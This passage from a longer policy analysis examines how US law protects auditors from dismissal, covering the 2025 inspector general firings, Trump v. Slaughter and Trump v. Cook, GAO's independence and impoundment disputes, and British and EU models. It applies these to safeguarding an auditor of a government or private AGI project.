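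Comey relied on the civil service law, which protects employees from dismissal without cause. Writing to Congress a month earlier would not have been enough to satisfy that law. Furman also had an easier practical problem, because Comey had already moved on and the department did not have to let her back in. Goldsmith notes that a few of the dismissed IGs were career officials with job protections. Those protections might keep them in government, but not necessarily as IGs.

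### The offices afterwards

Trump was slow to fill the empty posts. By September 2025 he had nominated IGs for five of the eight agencies in the lawsuit, and the Senate had confirmed one. In October more than 75 percent of presidentially appointed IG posts were vacant, according to a Partnership for Public Service figure that Pasternak cites.

Pasternak cites a Government Executive count in which six of eight new IGs had held political or policy-related jobs under Trump. At least three had worked for the head of the agency they now audit. Cheryl Mason, for example, advised the secretary of veterans affairs from January to July 2025 and became his department's IG in August. The law requires presidents to choose IGs without regard to political affiliation, but in practice enforcement depends on the Senate, which confirmed these nominees.

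An IG whom a president has appointed and kept is not necessarily lenient. Trump appointed Joseph Cuffari as IG of the Department of Homeland Security in his first term and kept him in January 2025. In March 2026 Cuffari told Congress that the department was systematically obstructing his office, that it had revoked or denied access to at least eight databases, and that in one case it was holding up a criminal investigation with national security implications. An agency has less need to remove its IG if it can withhold records from the IG's office.

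IG offices also lost about 12 percent of their staff between 2024 and 2026, according to Pasternak's analysis of federal personnel data. The Treasury Department's main IG office shrank from 224 people to 156, and the one at Veterans Affairs from 1,179 to 990. The administration cut staff across much of the government in the same period, so these figures do not show that it singled out auditors, though smaller offices can examine less.

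In the autumn of 2025 the White House withheld money from CIGIE. Legis1, a legislative news service, reports that this forced many IG websites offline, along with oversight.gov, the searchable site where most IGs publish their reports. A 2020 law requires CIGIE to run that site. The White House budget office restored the money in November. Until then, IGs whose websites were down would have struggled to meet the legal requirement to post reports online within three days.

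The available figures on audit output cannot show whether audits have become weaker. The potential savings that IGs identified fell by about 8 percent between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, well within the normal yearly variation. Many of the audits published in 2025 probably began before the dismissals. The totals also would not show whether an acting IG had quietly dropped an inquiry into a department head.

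Congress did much less than it had in 1981. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican who had long defended IGs, said there might be good reasons for the dismissals and asked to hear them. He also noted that Trump had not sent the required notice. Senator Rand Paul, whose committee has jurisdiction over IGs, believed many of them needed replacing. Three days after the emails, Goldsmith wrote that the IGs' independence now depended more on Congress than on the law, and he doubted Congress would resist.

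In July 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) demanded documents from CIGIE about problems the Government Accountability Office had found in how the council investigates misconduct inside IG offices. For example, final reports sometimes did not reflect the conclusions of the office that had carried out the investigation. The committee was considering whether to take responsibility for these investigations away from the council. Its concern seems legitimate, since IGs can misbehave too and somebody has to investigate them. But the inquiry did nothing to protect IGs from dismissal, and in August Legis1 still described stronger protection as something Congress might consider.

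### Which safeguards made a difference

| Safeguard | Effect on removals | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Congress | A formal delay in 2020, none in January 2025 | Atkinson and Linick spent the notice period on leave; the IGs dismissed in 2025 got no notice period |
| Detailed reasons | None | Trump gave Congress no reasons for the January 2025 dismissals |
| Going to court | A modest cost afterwards | Reyes found that Trump broke the law; back pay was undecided in July 2026 |
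| Limits on acting IGs | Delayed control of at least one office | Rocque ran the education office for over four months and reported obstruction |
| Senate confirmation | Slowed replacement | Grimm kept her office in 2020; many posts stayed empty in 2025 |
| Reaction in Congress | A political cost in 1981, little in 2025 | Reagan faced a hearing; Trump left a bipartisan letter unanswered |

In October 2025, weeks after the court's ruling, Trump removed Parisa Salehi, the IG of the Export-Import Bank. Pasternak reports that Trump again gave Congress neither proper notice nor a reason.

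The limits on acting IGs held up best, as Bauer and Goldsmith had expected. It is unclear whether they cover dismissals, but this has mattered little so far, since the education department's IG post went to someone who already worked there. The president can still choose an acting IG more to his liking from another IG's office, and by September 2025 Trump had replaced the acting heads of three offices.

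The president may also be able to widen the pool of eligible candidates. To qualify, a candidate must have worked in an IG's office for at least 90 of the 365 days before the post fell vacant. An administration that places political appointees in IG offices could therefore have eligible candidates for later vacancies within about three months. Legis1 reports that some offices now employ political appointees in management roles, a break with past practice. According to Shalev (2026), in *TRUMP BROKE THE LAW AND NOTHING HAPPENED*, a newsletter hostile to the president, Trump nominated one such appointee, Dennis Kirk, in August 2026 to lead the Interior Department IG's office, where he already worked.

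Dismissing an IG does not abolish the office, because most IG offices exist by statute. Most of USAID's own work has ended, but the Congressional Research Service reports that the agency's IG office still operates and now oversees aid money that the State Department manages.

Agency heads locked the IGs out before any court had reviewed the dismissals, and no safeguard stopped them. They could do this because they controlled the IGs' computers and offices. If Congress had controlled the IGs' accounts and building passes, Gor's emails would have been much less effective.

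## Whether the law can forbid an auditor's removal

The rule that Trump broke in January 2025 required him only to give Congress advance notice and his reasons. A rule allowing removal only for cause would be stronger, because a court could review whether an inspector general (IG) had neglected the job or misbehaved. Since June 2026, it has been doubtful whether Congress may impose such a rule within the US executive branch. By contrast, no constitutional principle entitles a company's chief executive to dismiss an auditor, and some European laws already limit companies' power to dismiss people who do similar work.

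### The argument of *Trump v. Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these. He told her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. His office had given the IGs a similar reason two months earlier.

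In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six justices held that the limit on removal was unconstitutional. Chief Justice John Roberts's argument has five steps:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one person, the president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed.
2. Nobody could do that alone, so Congress creates officers to help. The power they use belongs to the president.
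3. Voters can hold the president responsible for these officers only if the president controls them, and control requires the power to dismiss them at will.
4. Since the power to dismiss comes from the Constitution, Congress cannot limit it by statute, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon.
5. FTC commissioners use executive power, because they write binding rules, decide cases within the agency and sue companies in federal court.

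Roberts drew much of his historical support from the First Congress. In 1789 the House deleted a clause that made the secretary of foreign affairs "removable by the President", because the clause might suggest that Congress was granting a power the president already had. The main obstacle to his ruling was *Humphrey's Executor*, a unanimous 1935 decision that upheld the same limit on removing FTC commissioners. The Court reasoned then that the commission assisted Congress and the courts and used no executive power. Roberts called that description of the FTC "almost fictional" and overruled whatever remained of the decision.

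Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. She argued that the House in 1789 had decided only that a president could dismiss a secretary without permission from Congress, and had not considered whether Congress could set limits. Later Congresses and presidents had created dozens of agencies whose heads were protected from dismissal at will. Sotomayor also argued that a president can control an agency without the power to dismiss its heads at will. Presidents often choose an agency's chair and can influence its budget, and the old rule already let them remove a commissioner who did the job badly.

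She also repeated an observation from the 1935 decision that someone who holds office "only during the pleasure of another" cannot be relied on to stay independent of that person. Roberts did not need to deny this, because he thought that officers who use the president's power should not be independent of the president. His view is hard to apply to auditors because their work helps voters decide whom to blame. Roberts himself quotes Alexander Hamilton's hope that a single executive would make it easier for people to discover "the misconduct of the persons they trust".

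### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court let Lisa Cook keep her job as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to dismiss her in August 2025, accusing her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office. No president had fired a governor before in the bank's 111-year history. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), five justices upheld the governors' for-cause protection and held that a president must give a governor notice and a hearing before a removal takes effect.

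The majority relied on history, placing the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the First and Second Banks of the United States, which influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control. The ruling still leaves the governors somewhat exposed because, as Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* pointed out, the Court did not settle what counts as "cause". In dissent, Justice Clarence Thomas found no requirement of notice or a hearing in the statute and thought that a president could remove governors at will (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*).

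An IG would struggle to claim a similar tradition. The closest early equivalent is probably the comptroller of the Treasury, who examined the government's accounts. In 1789 James Madison argued that there might be strong reasons for such an officer not to serve at the executive's pleasure. Sotomayor relies on that remark. Roberts answers that Madison proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President", with the Senate's consent for each new term. Under that plan, the comptroller would have depended on both the president and the Senate, and the president could still have dismissed him.

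Cook stayed at work while the courts considered her claim, whereas agency heads locked the IGs out before the courts considered theirs. Because Cook could be removed only for cause, judges could decide whether that requirement was met while she was still in office. The IGs in *Storch v. Hegseth* were legally entitled to only one more month in their jobs.

### Where an inspector general falls

Roberts declined to define the limits of executive power, but in a passage that Thomas did not join, he wrote that some offices created by Congress may have none of it. He cited a 1976 decision that contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may merely help Congress legislate. An IG's lawyer could use this passage to argue that IGs have no executive power, since they investigate and report but write no rules for private parties and decide no cases.

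But Roberts also describes investigative powers as "quintessentially executive" in the same opinion. He accepts that Congress may set up independent agencies to assist with its own work, but not that it may "foist" them on the president, and an IG works inside a department under its head's general supervision. Besides informing Congress, IGs demand documents from contractors, and their investigations lead to prosecutions. America First Legal, a conservative legal group, filed the brief for Eric Soskin, the dismissed IG who sided with the government. The group argued that dismissal at will is the overwhelming default and that the Court's exceptions do not cover IGs.

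The government probably has the stronger argument as IG offices now stand. Congress could create an audit office with no criminal investigators and no power to subpoena private parties. That office would have a stronger claim to protection from removal, but it would also find out less. A dispute over the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, might be a better guide to how courts would treat such an office than another case about a regulator. Sotomayor lists the board among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

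IGs might also be protected from removal as "inferior officers", officials with limited executive authority who work under a superior, such as a department head, who answers to the president. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court has twice let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. In the later case, *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld protection for an independent counsel who investigated crimes by senior officials.

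Goldsmith (Lawfare, 2025) concludes that an IG is probably an inferior officer, mainly because the agency head supervises the IG. He puts little trust in *Morrison*, which he calls "shriveled and maybe-dead". Roberts did not say what *Slaughter* means for inferior officers. Sotomayor doubted that Roberts's reasoning could stop at agency heads, because he wanted a chain of dependence that reached the "lowest officers". At the hearing, the government's lawyer did not deny that the logic of the government's argument extended to inferior officers.

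Lower courts have only begun to consider whether inferior officers' removal protections survive *Slaughter*. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, report that the judge in the first such case upheld them. That is encouraging for IGs, but a higher court could disagree, and the ruling may not extend to IGs because they can refuse orders that other inferior officers may have to follow.

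Law professor Zachary Price argues in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Legal and Practical Independence after Slaughter and Cook* that Congress should be able to protect inferior officers from dismissal if their superiors have some other adequate means of control, such as reversing their decisions or giving them binding orders. An agency head normally has neither power over an IG's audit. Under Price's test, the freedom that makes an IG useful would therefore count against protecting the IG from dismissal. An IG could reply that there is nothing to reverse, because an audit report changes no policy unless the agency head accepts its recommendations, and that the president and agency head therefore still control every decision except what the auditor writes.

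Whether the law can protect an officer from removal may also depend on who appoints the officer. The Court's earlier decision, from 1886, concerned inferior officers appointed by a department head, and a special court appointed the independent counsel in *Morrison*. Presidents appoint the IGs of large agencies. If Congress let department heads appoint them instead, for-cause protection might be easier to defend, but the heads would be choosing their own auditors.

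*Slaughter* might even help one IG. The Postal Service's IG can be removed only for cause, by governors who can themselves be removed only for cause, and in 2010 the Court rejected two such layers of protection. If *Slaughter* means that a president can dismiss the governors at will, the IG's job would be protected by only one layer.

### Notice and replacements

The notice requirement is a weaker limit than for-cause removal, but Goldsmith still wrote in Lawfare that the administration had "a pretty strong argument" that the requirement was unconstitutional. *Slaughter* came 17 months later and has probably made that argument stronger, since a president who may dismiss an officer at will seemingly need not keep that officer for a month first.

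Congress may still be able to require the president to explain a removal afterwards, as it did in the original Inspector General Act of 1978. This requirement leaves the president free to act at once, so it interferes less with the power Roberts describes.

Goldsmith considers the limits on replacements valid. The case for them rests on the Constitution's rules for appointments, which give the Senate a vote on senior posts and let Congress decide who appoints inferior officers. A president who can dismiss an IG therefore does not automatically have the power to install a successor. Acting officials fill such posts without the Senate's consent only because Congress allows it, so Congress can require that the acting IG come from the IG offices without forcing the president to keep anyone.

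The law professors Aaron Nielson and Christopher Walker use the term "anti-removal power" for discouraging a dismissal instead of forbidding it. The Yale Journal on Regulation commentary on the 2022 reforms traces the idea to the founders. Hamilton observed that a president should hesitate to dismiss someone if the Senate might reject the replacement. Madison, who opposed legal limits on removal, thought Congress could make an unjustified dismissal politically painful. The 2022 act has another provision of this kind. A president who has not nominated an IG within 210 days of a vacancy must tell Congress why and give a target date for the nomination.

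The Senate can apply this pressure effectively when it wants to. Price recounts that after a federal prosecutor opened a criminal investigation into the Federal Reserve's spending on a building renovation, Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, held up all confirmations to the Fed's board until the government dropped the investigation.

Hamilton's argument works less well for auditors, because it assumes that the president wants the job filled. A president who dismisses a treasury secretary needs another one, but he might be content with no IG. If the Senate refuses to confirm a bad nominee, it may give him the vacancy he wants. The rule that the first assistant takes over is valuable because it keeps the office working while the post is vacant.

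The same problem affects some of the ideas for reining in regulators after *Slaughter*. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of members before a commission may act. A president who dismissed the opposing party's members could not then run the commission with the few who were left. But in an audit office with several heads, the same rule would let the president stop every audit by dismissing enough of the heads.

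The removals of 2025 severely tested the anti-removal power, and Congress made little use of it. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, an article in Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, was prompted by the IGs' election of Cheryl Mason, the veterans affairs IG, to lead their joint council. It calls the claim that Trump has brought the IGs under his control largely but not entirely correct, and puts much of the blame on Congress. Nielson and Walker never claimed that Congress would always use its tools, but an auditor who depends on those tools is safe only while enough legislators care to use them, and legislators of the president's own party may have reasons not to.

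### Legal protection and a reputation for independence

Legal protection may matter less than this dispute suggests. Price reports that Neal Devins and David Lewis studied federal agencies in 2023 and found little correlation between legal protection from dismissal and a reputation for independence in practice. He gives the example of attorneys general, whom presidents could always dismiss at will but who, until the current administration, tried to protect the independence of their legal judgements. He also cites President Biden's appointees to the FTC, who had for-cause protection and pursued an agenda that the White House supported. The Federal Reserve has both legal protection and a strong reputation for independence, but Price attributes that reputation partly to its standing among economists and bankers.

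The finding is a reason not to rely on a clause in a statute, but it doesn't show that the clause is useless. Congress may have protected the agencies it expected to face the most pressure, and those agencies might have looked even less independent without the protection. Reputation is also an imperfect measure, since an agency that quietly drops a difficult inquiry may keep a good name for years.

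The comparison also covers agencies in general, many of which make policy. Commissioners who share a president's aims may carry them out willingly, so a low independence score need not mean that anyone threatened them. An auditor is more likely to need protection, because an honest report can damage the person who decides whether the auditor stays. Price thinks job protection matters more to career officials, who depend on their salaries, than to commissioners, who can expect good jobs elsewhere. Many of an audit office's staff are career officials, so protecting them may matter as much as protecting the person in charge.

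### Who can dismiss whom in a company

The president's constitutional powers have no bearing on who may dismiss a private company's employees, but American company law gives a company auditor little protection. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose corporation statute puts the board in charge of the business. The bylaws or the board set how officers are chosen and how long they serve, and a board can normally dismiss an officer at any time. An officer with a contract may win compensation but will rarely get the job back.

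The board may also leave decisions about senior staff to the chief executive, who could then dismiss the head of internal audit. A bylaw can reserve that decision for the board or its audit committee, but a board with the usual power to amend the bylaws can repeal it. A clause in the company's certificate of incorporation is harder to change, since amending it generally requires a shareholder vote as well as board approval.

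Directors have more protection from the chief executive than officers do. Directors cannot remove one another, but shareholders with a majority of the votes can generally remove them with or without cause. The main exception is a board with staggered terms, where shareholders can remove directors only for cause unless the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. A chief executive who holds most of the votes can therefore usually replace the directors who are protecting the auditor.

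European law restricts the dismissal of some internal monitors. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises on the law and monitors whether the organization obeys it. Under Article 38(3), the organization may not instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or dismiss or penalize the officer for doing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.

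This rule prohibits dismissal only for a particular motive, so management can claim a different one. German law closes that gap. If a company is required to appoint a data protection officer, it can dismiss that officer only for a serious cause, whether or not the dismissal is related to data protection. Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its officer in 2018 after about six months, saying that it was reorganizing and would outsource the work. German courts held that a reorganization was not a sufficient cause, and the case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In June 2022 that court ruled that a country may give officers this extra protection, provided that it does not undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, a national law could not force a company to keep an officer who was no longer qualified or did not do the job properly.

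A company's claim that it removed someone because of a reorganization, like the explanation "changing priorities", may be true and is hard to disprove. Under the EU rule alone, the dispute would have been about why Leistritz acted. The German rule also required the company to show a serious reason, which it could not do.

Under a 2013 EU directive, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role, meaning the people who oversee management and do not run the bank. The head of risk management can also go directly to them. This prevents an angry chief executive from acting alone, but the directive does not require the board to have a good reason for approving the removal. A head of risk management is not strictly an auditor, though the same rule would suit one.

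### What a legislature could give an AGI developer's auditor

The table applies these rules to a US state project and to a private company. It assumes the state project's auditor is a federal officer in the executive branch.

| Protection | Auditor in a US state project | Auditor in a private company |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal only for cause | Doubtful; the best hope is inferior-officer status | Available by statute |
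| Notice and a waiting period | Doubtful since *Slaughter* | Available by statute |
| Another body's consent to dismissal | Very doubtful if it can overrule the president | Available; the body could be the board or a regulator |
| Limits on who may replace the auditor | Probably valid | Available by statute |
| Fixed term | Valid, but the president could probably end it early | Available, and more useful alongside a requirement of cause |

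Congress has much more freedom with a company, but it would have to choose carefully who enforces the protection. If a federal regulator had to approve the auditor's dismissal, a company on good terms with the president might get approval easily, because after *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss the regulator's heads at will. A hostile president could also use the regulator against the company. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, warned in a separate opinion that a business out of favour could now face coordinated pressure from several agencies. A right to challenge the dismissal in court, with the auditor staying in post until a judge rules, would depend less on the president.

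If the United States absorbed a company's AGI work into a federal agency, the company's auditor might become a federal officer, and a previously valid requirement of cause for removal might no longer bind the president. Congress could reduce that risk by leaving the work with a private contractor and making the auditor's protection a condition of the contract, but the officials who managed the contract would still answer to the president.

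## Audit offices that belong to the legislature

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) belongs to the legislative branch, unlike the offices of inspectors general (IGs), and the president cannot dismiss its head, the comptroller general. Congress created GAO in 1921 to check how the executive branch spends public money. Britain's National Audit Office has much the same relationship with Parliament. GAO has nearly 3,000 employees and a budget of more than $900 million, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*.

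GAO fared better than the IGs in 2025 and most of 2026. But Congress cannot give GAO power to carry out the law, and GAO still needs the executive branch to hand over documents.

### A single 15-year term

The statute, in govinfo's *Title 31—Money and Finance*, limits the comptroller general to one 15-year term. A comptroller general can therefore outlast any president and has no reason to soften reports to win reappointment.

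When the post becomes vacant, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three people to the president, who may ask for more names. The Senate must confirm the nominee. Its members are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the senior member from each party on two oversight committees. A party that controls both chambers therefore holds six of the ten seats.

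Congress can remove a comptroller general by impeachment or by joint resolution. A joint resolution requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and it can be based only on permanent disability, inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance, or a felony or other seriously immoral conduct. The president can veto the resolution, and two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto. David Walker, comptroller general from 1998 to 2008, says in Marketplace's *Here's why you should care who leads the Government Accountability Office* (2026) that Congress has never removed one.

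When the comptroller general's post is vacant, the deputy runs GAO. The president appoints the deputy too, with the Senate's consent. If there is no deputy, a GAO employee designated by the comptroller general takes over, and the president has no statutory role in that choice.

### What GAO may not do

A 1985 law gave the comptroller general much more power. It set limits on the federal deficit, which were to fall to zero by 1991. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by too much, the comptroller general would decide how much to cut from each programme, and the president had to order exactly those cuts. Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the law, sued within hours of its signing.

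In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that the comptroller general's role under the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings deficit-reduction act was unconstitutional. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that Congress may not carry out the laws it writes. The comptroller general was carrying one out, because he had to interpret the act, judge the facts and give instructions that bound the president. Since Congress could remove him, it would in effect control how the government executed the law. Burger quoted the lower court's remark that an officer must fear "the authority that can remove him, and not the authority that appointed him".

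Justice Byron White objected in dissent that this control was imaginary, because removing the officer by joint resolution would take even more cooperation between the parties than an impeachment. Burger replied that the separation of powers could not depend on whether an officer was on good terms with Congress, and that the wish to avoid removal would influence the officer even if Congress never used its power.

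The Court could have struck down the removal rule and let the comptroller general keep his new power over the budget. It left the rule in place, partly because striking it down might have made him subservient to the executive, so he lost the budget power.

The same limit would apply if Congress set up a similar office to audit a government AGI project. The office could publish a finding that the project had skipped half its safety tests, but Congress could not give it the power to approve or block the next model. An executive officer could hold that power, but since *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss that officer at will.

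### Twelve findings and no lawsuit

GAO's main dispute with the Trump administration has been over impoundment, where the executive delays or withholds money that Congress has approved. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act* explains that under a 1974 law, a president who wants to cancel spending must send Congress a special message. The president may then hold the money for 45 days, but must release it unless Congress agrees to cancel it.

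In June 2025 GAO found that the agency that funds libraries and museums had withheld grants illegally. In *Department of Energy* (2025), GAO reached a similar conclusion about money for schools, described its role as "procedural", and took no position on the policy. KANW's *Watchdog agency says Trump violated law for sixth time* (2025) reports that GAO had found six violations by September. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026) cites a Federal News Network figure of 12 by December 2026.

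On Friday 25 September 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, Trump proposed cancelling more than $800 million in spending. This was a "pocket rescission", because the money would expire long before the end of the 45 days Congress has to consider such a proposal. Boston 25 News' *Watchdog says Trump can't cancel more than $800M in spending* reports that GAO told Congress the following Tuesday that this was illegal. Trump had used the same method a year earlier on $4.9 billion of foreign aid, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him.

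Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has told agencies to treat GAO's legal opinions as non-binding, according to the Colorado Politics opinion article *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025). He is right that they do not bind agencies, and after *Bowsher* it is hard to see how they could.

Vought has also accused GAO of judging legality by which party holds the White House. He could point to its 2021 decision that President Biden's pause in building Trump's border wall was a lawful delay. But GAO has cleared Trump's administration too. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Latest Round of Impoundment Decisions Shows the Importance of the GAO* reports that GAO found no violation when the Interior Department stopped payments for water recycling and restarted them about a month later.

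The 1974 law lets the comptroller general sue to force the release of impounded money. In autumn 2025 the Supreme Court suggested that nobody else may have standing to sue under that law, according to *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* (Morley, 2025). GAO has used the power only once, in 1975, and the government released the money before the court ruled. Gene Dodaro, then comptroller general, told Congress in February 2025 that GAO was preparing for a possible lawsuit, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags ICA Violations, Remains Undecided on Lawsuits*. As of November 2026 GAO had still not sued, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*, which relays Politico's reporting.

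A lawsuit would be slow and risky. GAO must first explain the case to Congress and then wait 25 days, not counting long recesses, so it could not have sued in time to save money that expired in five days. The government could also argue that going to court to enforce a law is executive work, which an officer removable by Congress may not do. The Court mentioned GAO's power to sue in *Bowsher* but did not rule on it. If GAO sued and lost on that ground, it could no longer threaten to sue.

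### The cost-cutters and the budget

In 2025 the White House tried to place a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting group, inside GAO. GAO refused and published a letter explaining that it works for Congress and is not subject to executive orders. The administration did not control GAO's building or computers, so it could not lock anyone out as agency heads had done to the IGs. GAO later audited DOGE. *GAO Pans DOGE's Savings Claims, Ethics Practices* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports that GAO found DOGE's claim to have saved $110 billion on contracts, grants and leases relied on incorrect and opaque estimates.

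GAO is more exposed to Congress, which sets its budget. FedScoop's *GAO’s IT division has been ‘hard hit’ by departures* reports that the office kept roughly the same funding despite a proposed 40 percent cut, but almost 200 employees left. Vought said Congress had tried to cut GAO's budget because the office was too partisan. For fiscal year 2027, GAO requested $860 million, 5.9 percent more than the year before, to pay for about 10 percent fewer staff than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024. A president who wants a smaller GAO has to persuade Congress, which is easier if his party controls it.

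### A vacancy after 15 years

Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, a longtime GAO employee, became acting comptroller general the next day. She was still in charge in early December 2026.

On 16 November, soon after the elections and with Republicans about to lose control of the Senate, Trump had nominated Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy, to head GAO. Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*, calls it unprecedented to nominate a senior White House budget official for the post. Ueland had also overseen the dismantling of USAID, which GAO was investigating. By the usual standards of internal audit, he should not audit work he had just been running.

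Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, said the commission never met to discuss candidates. Its six Republican members sent Trump three names, including Ueland's, according to a Roll Call account in RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026). Democrats complained that they had less than 24 hours to suggest anyone. When Congress chose Dodaro, the process took a year and included interviews with 13 applicants, according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

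Dodaro and Walker argue that the law requires the commission to draw up its list jointly. RedState, a partisan Republican site, correctly replies that the statute doesn't require the parties to agree. The statute also doesn't explicitly make the president choose from the list. But it gives a commission the job of recommending people, and six members who send in names without meeting are arguably not acting as a commission. Senator James Lankford, a Republican who supports Ueland, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but was unsure whether it had followed the spirit.

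Ueland told senators that he would be nobody's "stooge" or "lackey", and promised to take legal advice on which cases he should stay out of. He said he had deliberately not read GAO's impoundment findings so that he would not prejudge them. On 1 December the committee approved him 8 to 7 along party lines (FedScoop, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*). Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, then kept him out of a group vote on several nominees (Heckman 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*). The full Senate had not yet voted.

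A long term makes each appointment matter more. If the Senate confirmed Ueland that December, he could stay until late 2041, and the rules that protect an independent auditor would also protect him if he turned out to be compliant. A group of 540 former GAO employees warned the committee that even rigorous work becomes easy to dismiss once one party regards the office's leadership as partisan.

Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) cites the budget analyst Bobby Kogan, who notes that Democrats could remove Ueland in 2029 if they held the presidency and both chambers. They would also need to overcome a Senate filibuster and allege one of the listed causes, but the Court in *Bowsher* thought terms such as "inefficiency" broad enough to cover many kinds of disagreement with Congress. White's argument that removal needs cooperation between the parties is weaker when one party controls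 all three.

### The British version

Britain gives the opposition more influence over the choice. Under the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011, the prime minister can propose a comptroller and auditor general to the House of Commons only with the agreement of the chair of its Public Accounts Committee, who is by convention an opposition MP. A similar rule in the United States would have let one Democrat block Ueland's nomination.

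The comptroller and auditor general, who heads the National Audit Office, serves a single term of ten years. Before the 2011 act, the post had no fixed term. Sir John Bourn held it for 20 years and left in 2008 after criticism of his spending on travel and meals. The act also gave the office a board, with a majority of outside members, that oversees how the office is run but cannot tell the comptroller what to examine or conclude.

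The monarch can remove the comptroller only after both Houses of Parliament formally request it. The act lists no grounds for removal, so the protection comes from needing both Houses to agree. A government with a majority usually controls the Commons but often does not control the Lords.

A group of MPs called the Public Accounts Commission examines the office's budget each year and presents it to the Commons. The Commission takes advice from the Treasury, which the office audits, but the Treasury does not decide the amount.

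The National Audit Act 1983 lets the National Audit Office examine the economy, efficiency and effectiveness of public spending, but not question the merits of a department's policy objectives. The office can report that a railway is ten years late and cost twice the estimate, for example, but not that Britain should have built hospitals instead. Under the same rule, auditors of a state AGI project could not say that the safety conditions were too lax if ministers had set them as policy, so ministers could avoid an awkward audit question by making it a matter of policy.

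### Getting the documents

Rules about removing an auditor are of little use if the auditor cannot see the records. Brookings' *New data on GAO’s role in appropriations oversight* notes that GAO relies on the executive branch to comply voluntarily. Peters told Ueland that Ueland's office was refusing to cooperate with GAO's audits.

When the library and museum agency did not answer GAO's questions, GAO used sworn testimony, court cases, a public spending database and the agency's own website. GAO's *Institute of Museum and Library Services* (2025) found a violation this way because grants leave public traces. A dangerous result in an AGI developer's internal tests might not leave such evidence in public.

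The law gives GAO a way to demand records:

1. The comptroller general sends the agency a written request, and the agency has 20 days to respond.
2. If the agency still withholds the record, the comptroller general can report this to the president and Congress.
3. After another 20 days, the comptroller general can sue.

The executive can block the lawsuit. GAO may not sue for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The president or the White House budget director, currently Vought, can also certify that a record concerns, for instance, internal deliberations, and that releasing it would seriously impair the government's work.

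GAO's best-known attempt to sue for records failed even though no one had issued such a certificate. In 2001 two Democratic congressmen asked GAO to find out whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy policy task force had been meeting. Cheney refused to release the records, and Walker sued him in February 2002. In *Walker v. Cheney*, decided that December, Judge John Bates dismissed the case because Walker lacked standing. Walker had suffered no personal injury, and neither chamber of Congress nor any committee had authorized the lawsuit or subpoenaed the records. Bates did not decide whether Cheney had to hand over the records. Walker did not appeal.

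In 2017 Congress passed a law confirming that the comptroller general may sue for records. This addresses Bates's point that Congress had not authorized the lawsuit. The law may not fully solve the problem, because the Constitution requires an injury before anyone can sue, and Congress cannot waive that requirement.

GAO's access is worst at the intelligence agencies. It stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough access. In 2010 Congress required the director of national intelligence to write rules for GAO's access, but the rules still let agencies withhold information about their core intelligence work. A president who classed parts of an AGI project as foreign intelligence could probably keep GAO out of them. Secret agencies can still be audited, however. Britain's National Audit Office audits the accounts of its intelligence agencies, and the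 government publishes only a combined summary.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) might be unable to audit a private AGI developer, because its authority mostly covers federal programmes and federal money. Congress would have to pass a law before GAO could examine a company that had no federal funding and no role in a federal programme.

### Whether anyone follows the advice

GAO tracks its recommendations for four years and typically reports that agencies have carried out about three-quarters of them by then. By its own count, its work also produced $62.5 billion in financial benefits in a recent year. Unlike the potential savings that IGs report, this figure is meant to include only benefits from actions that an agency or Congress has taken.

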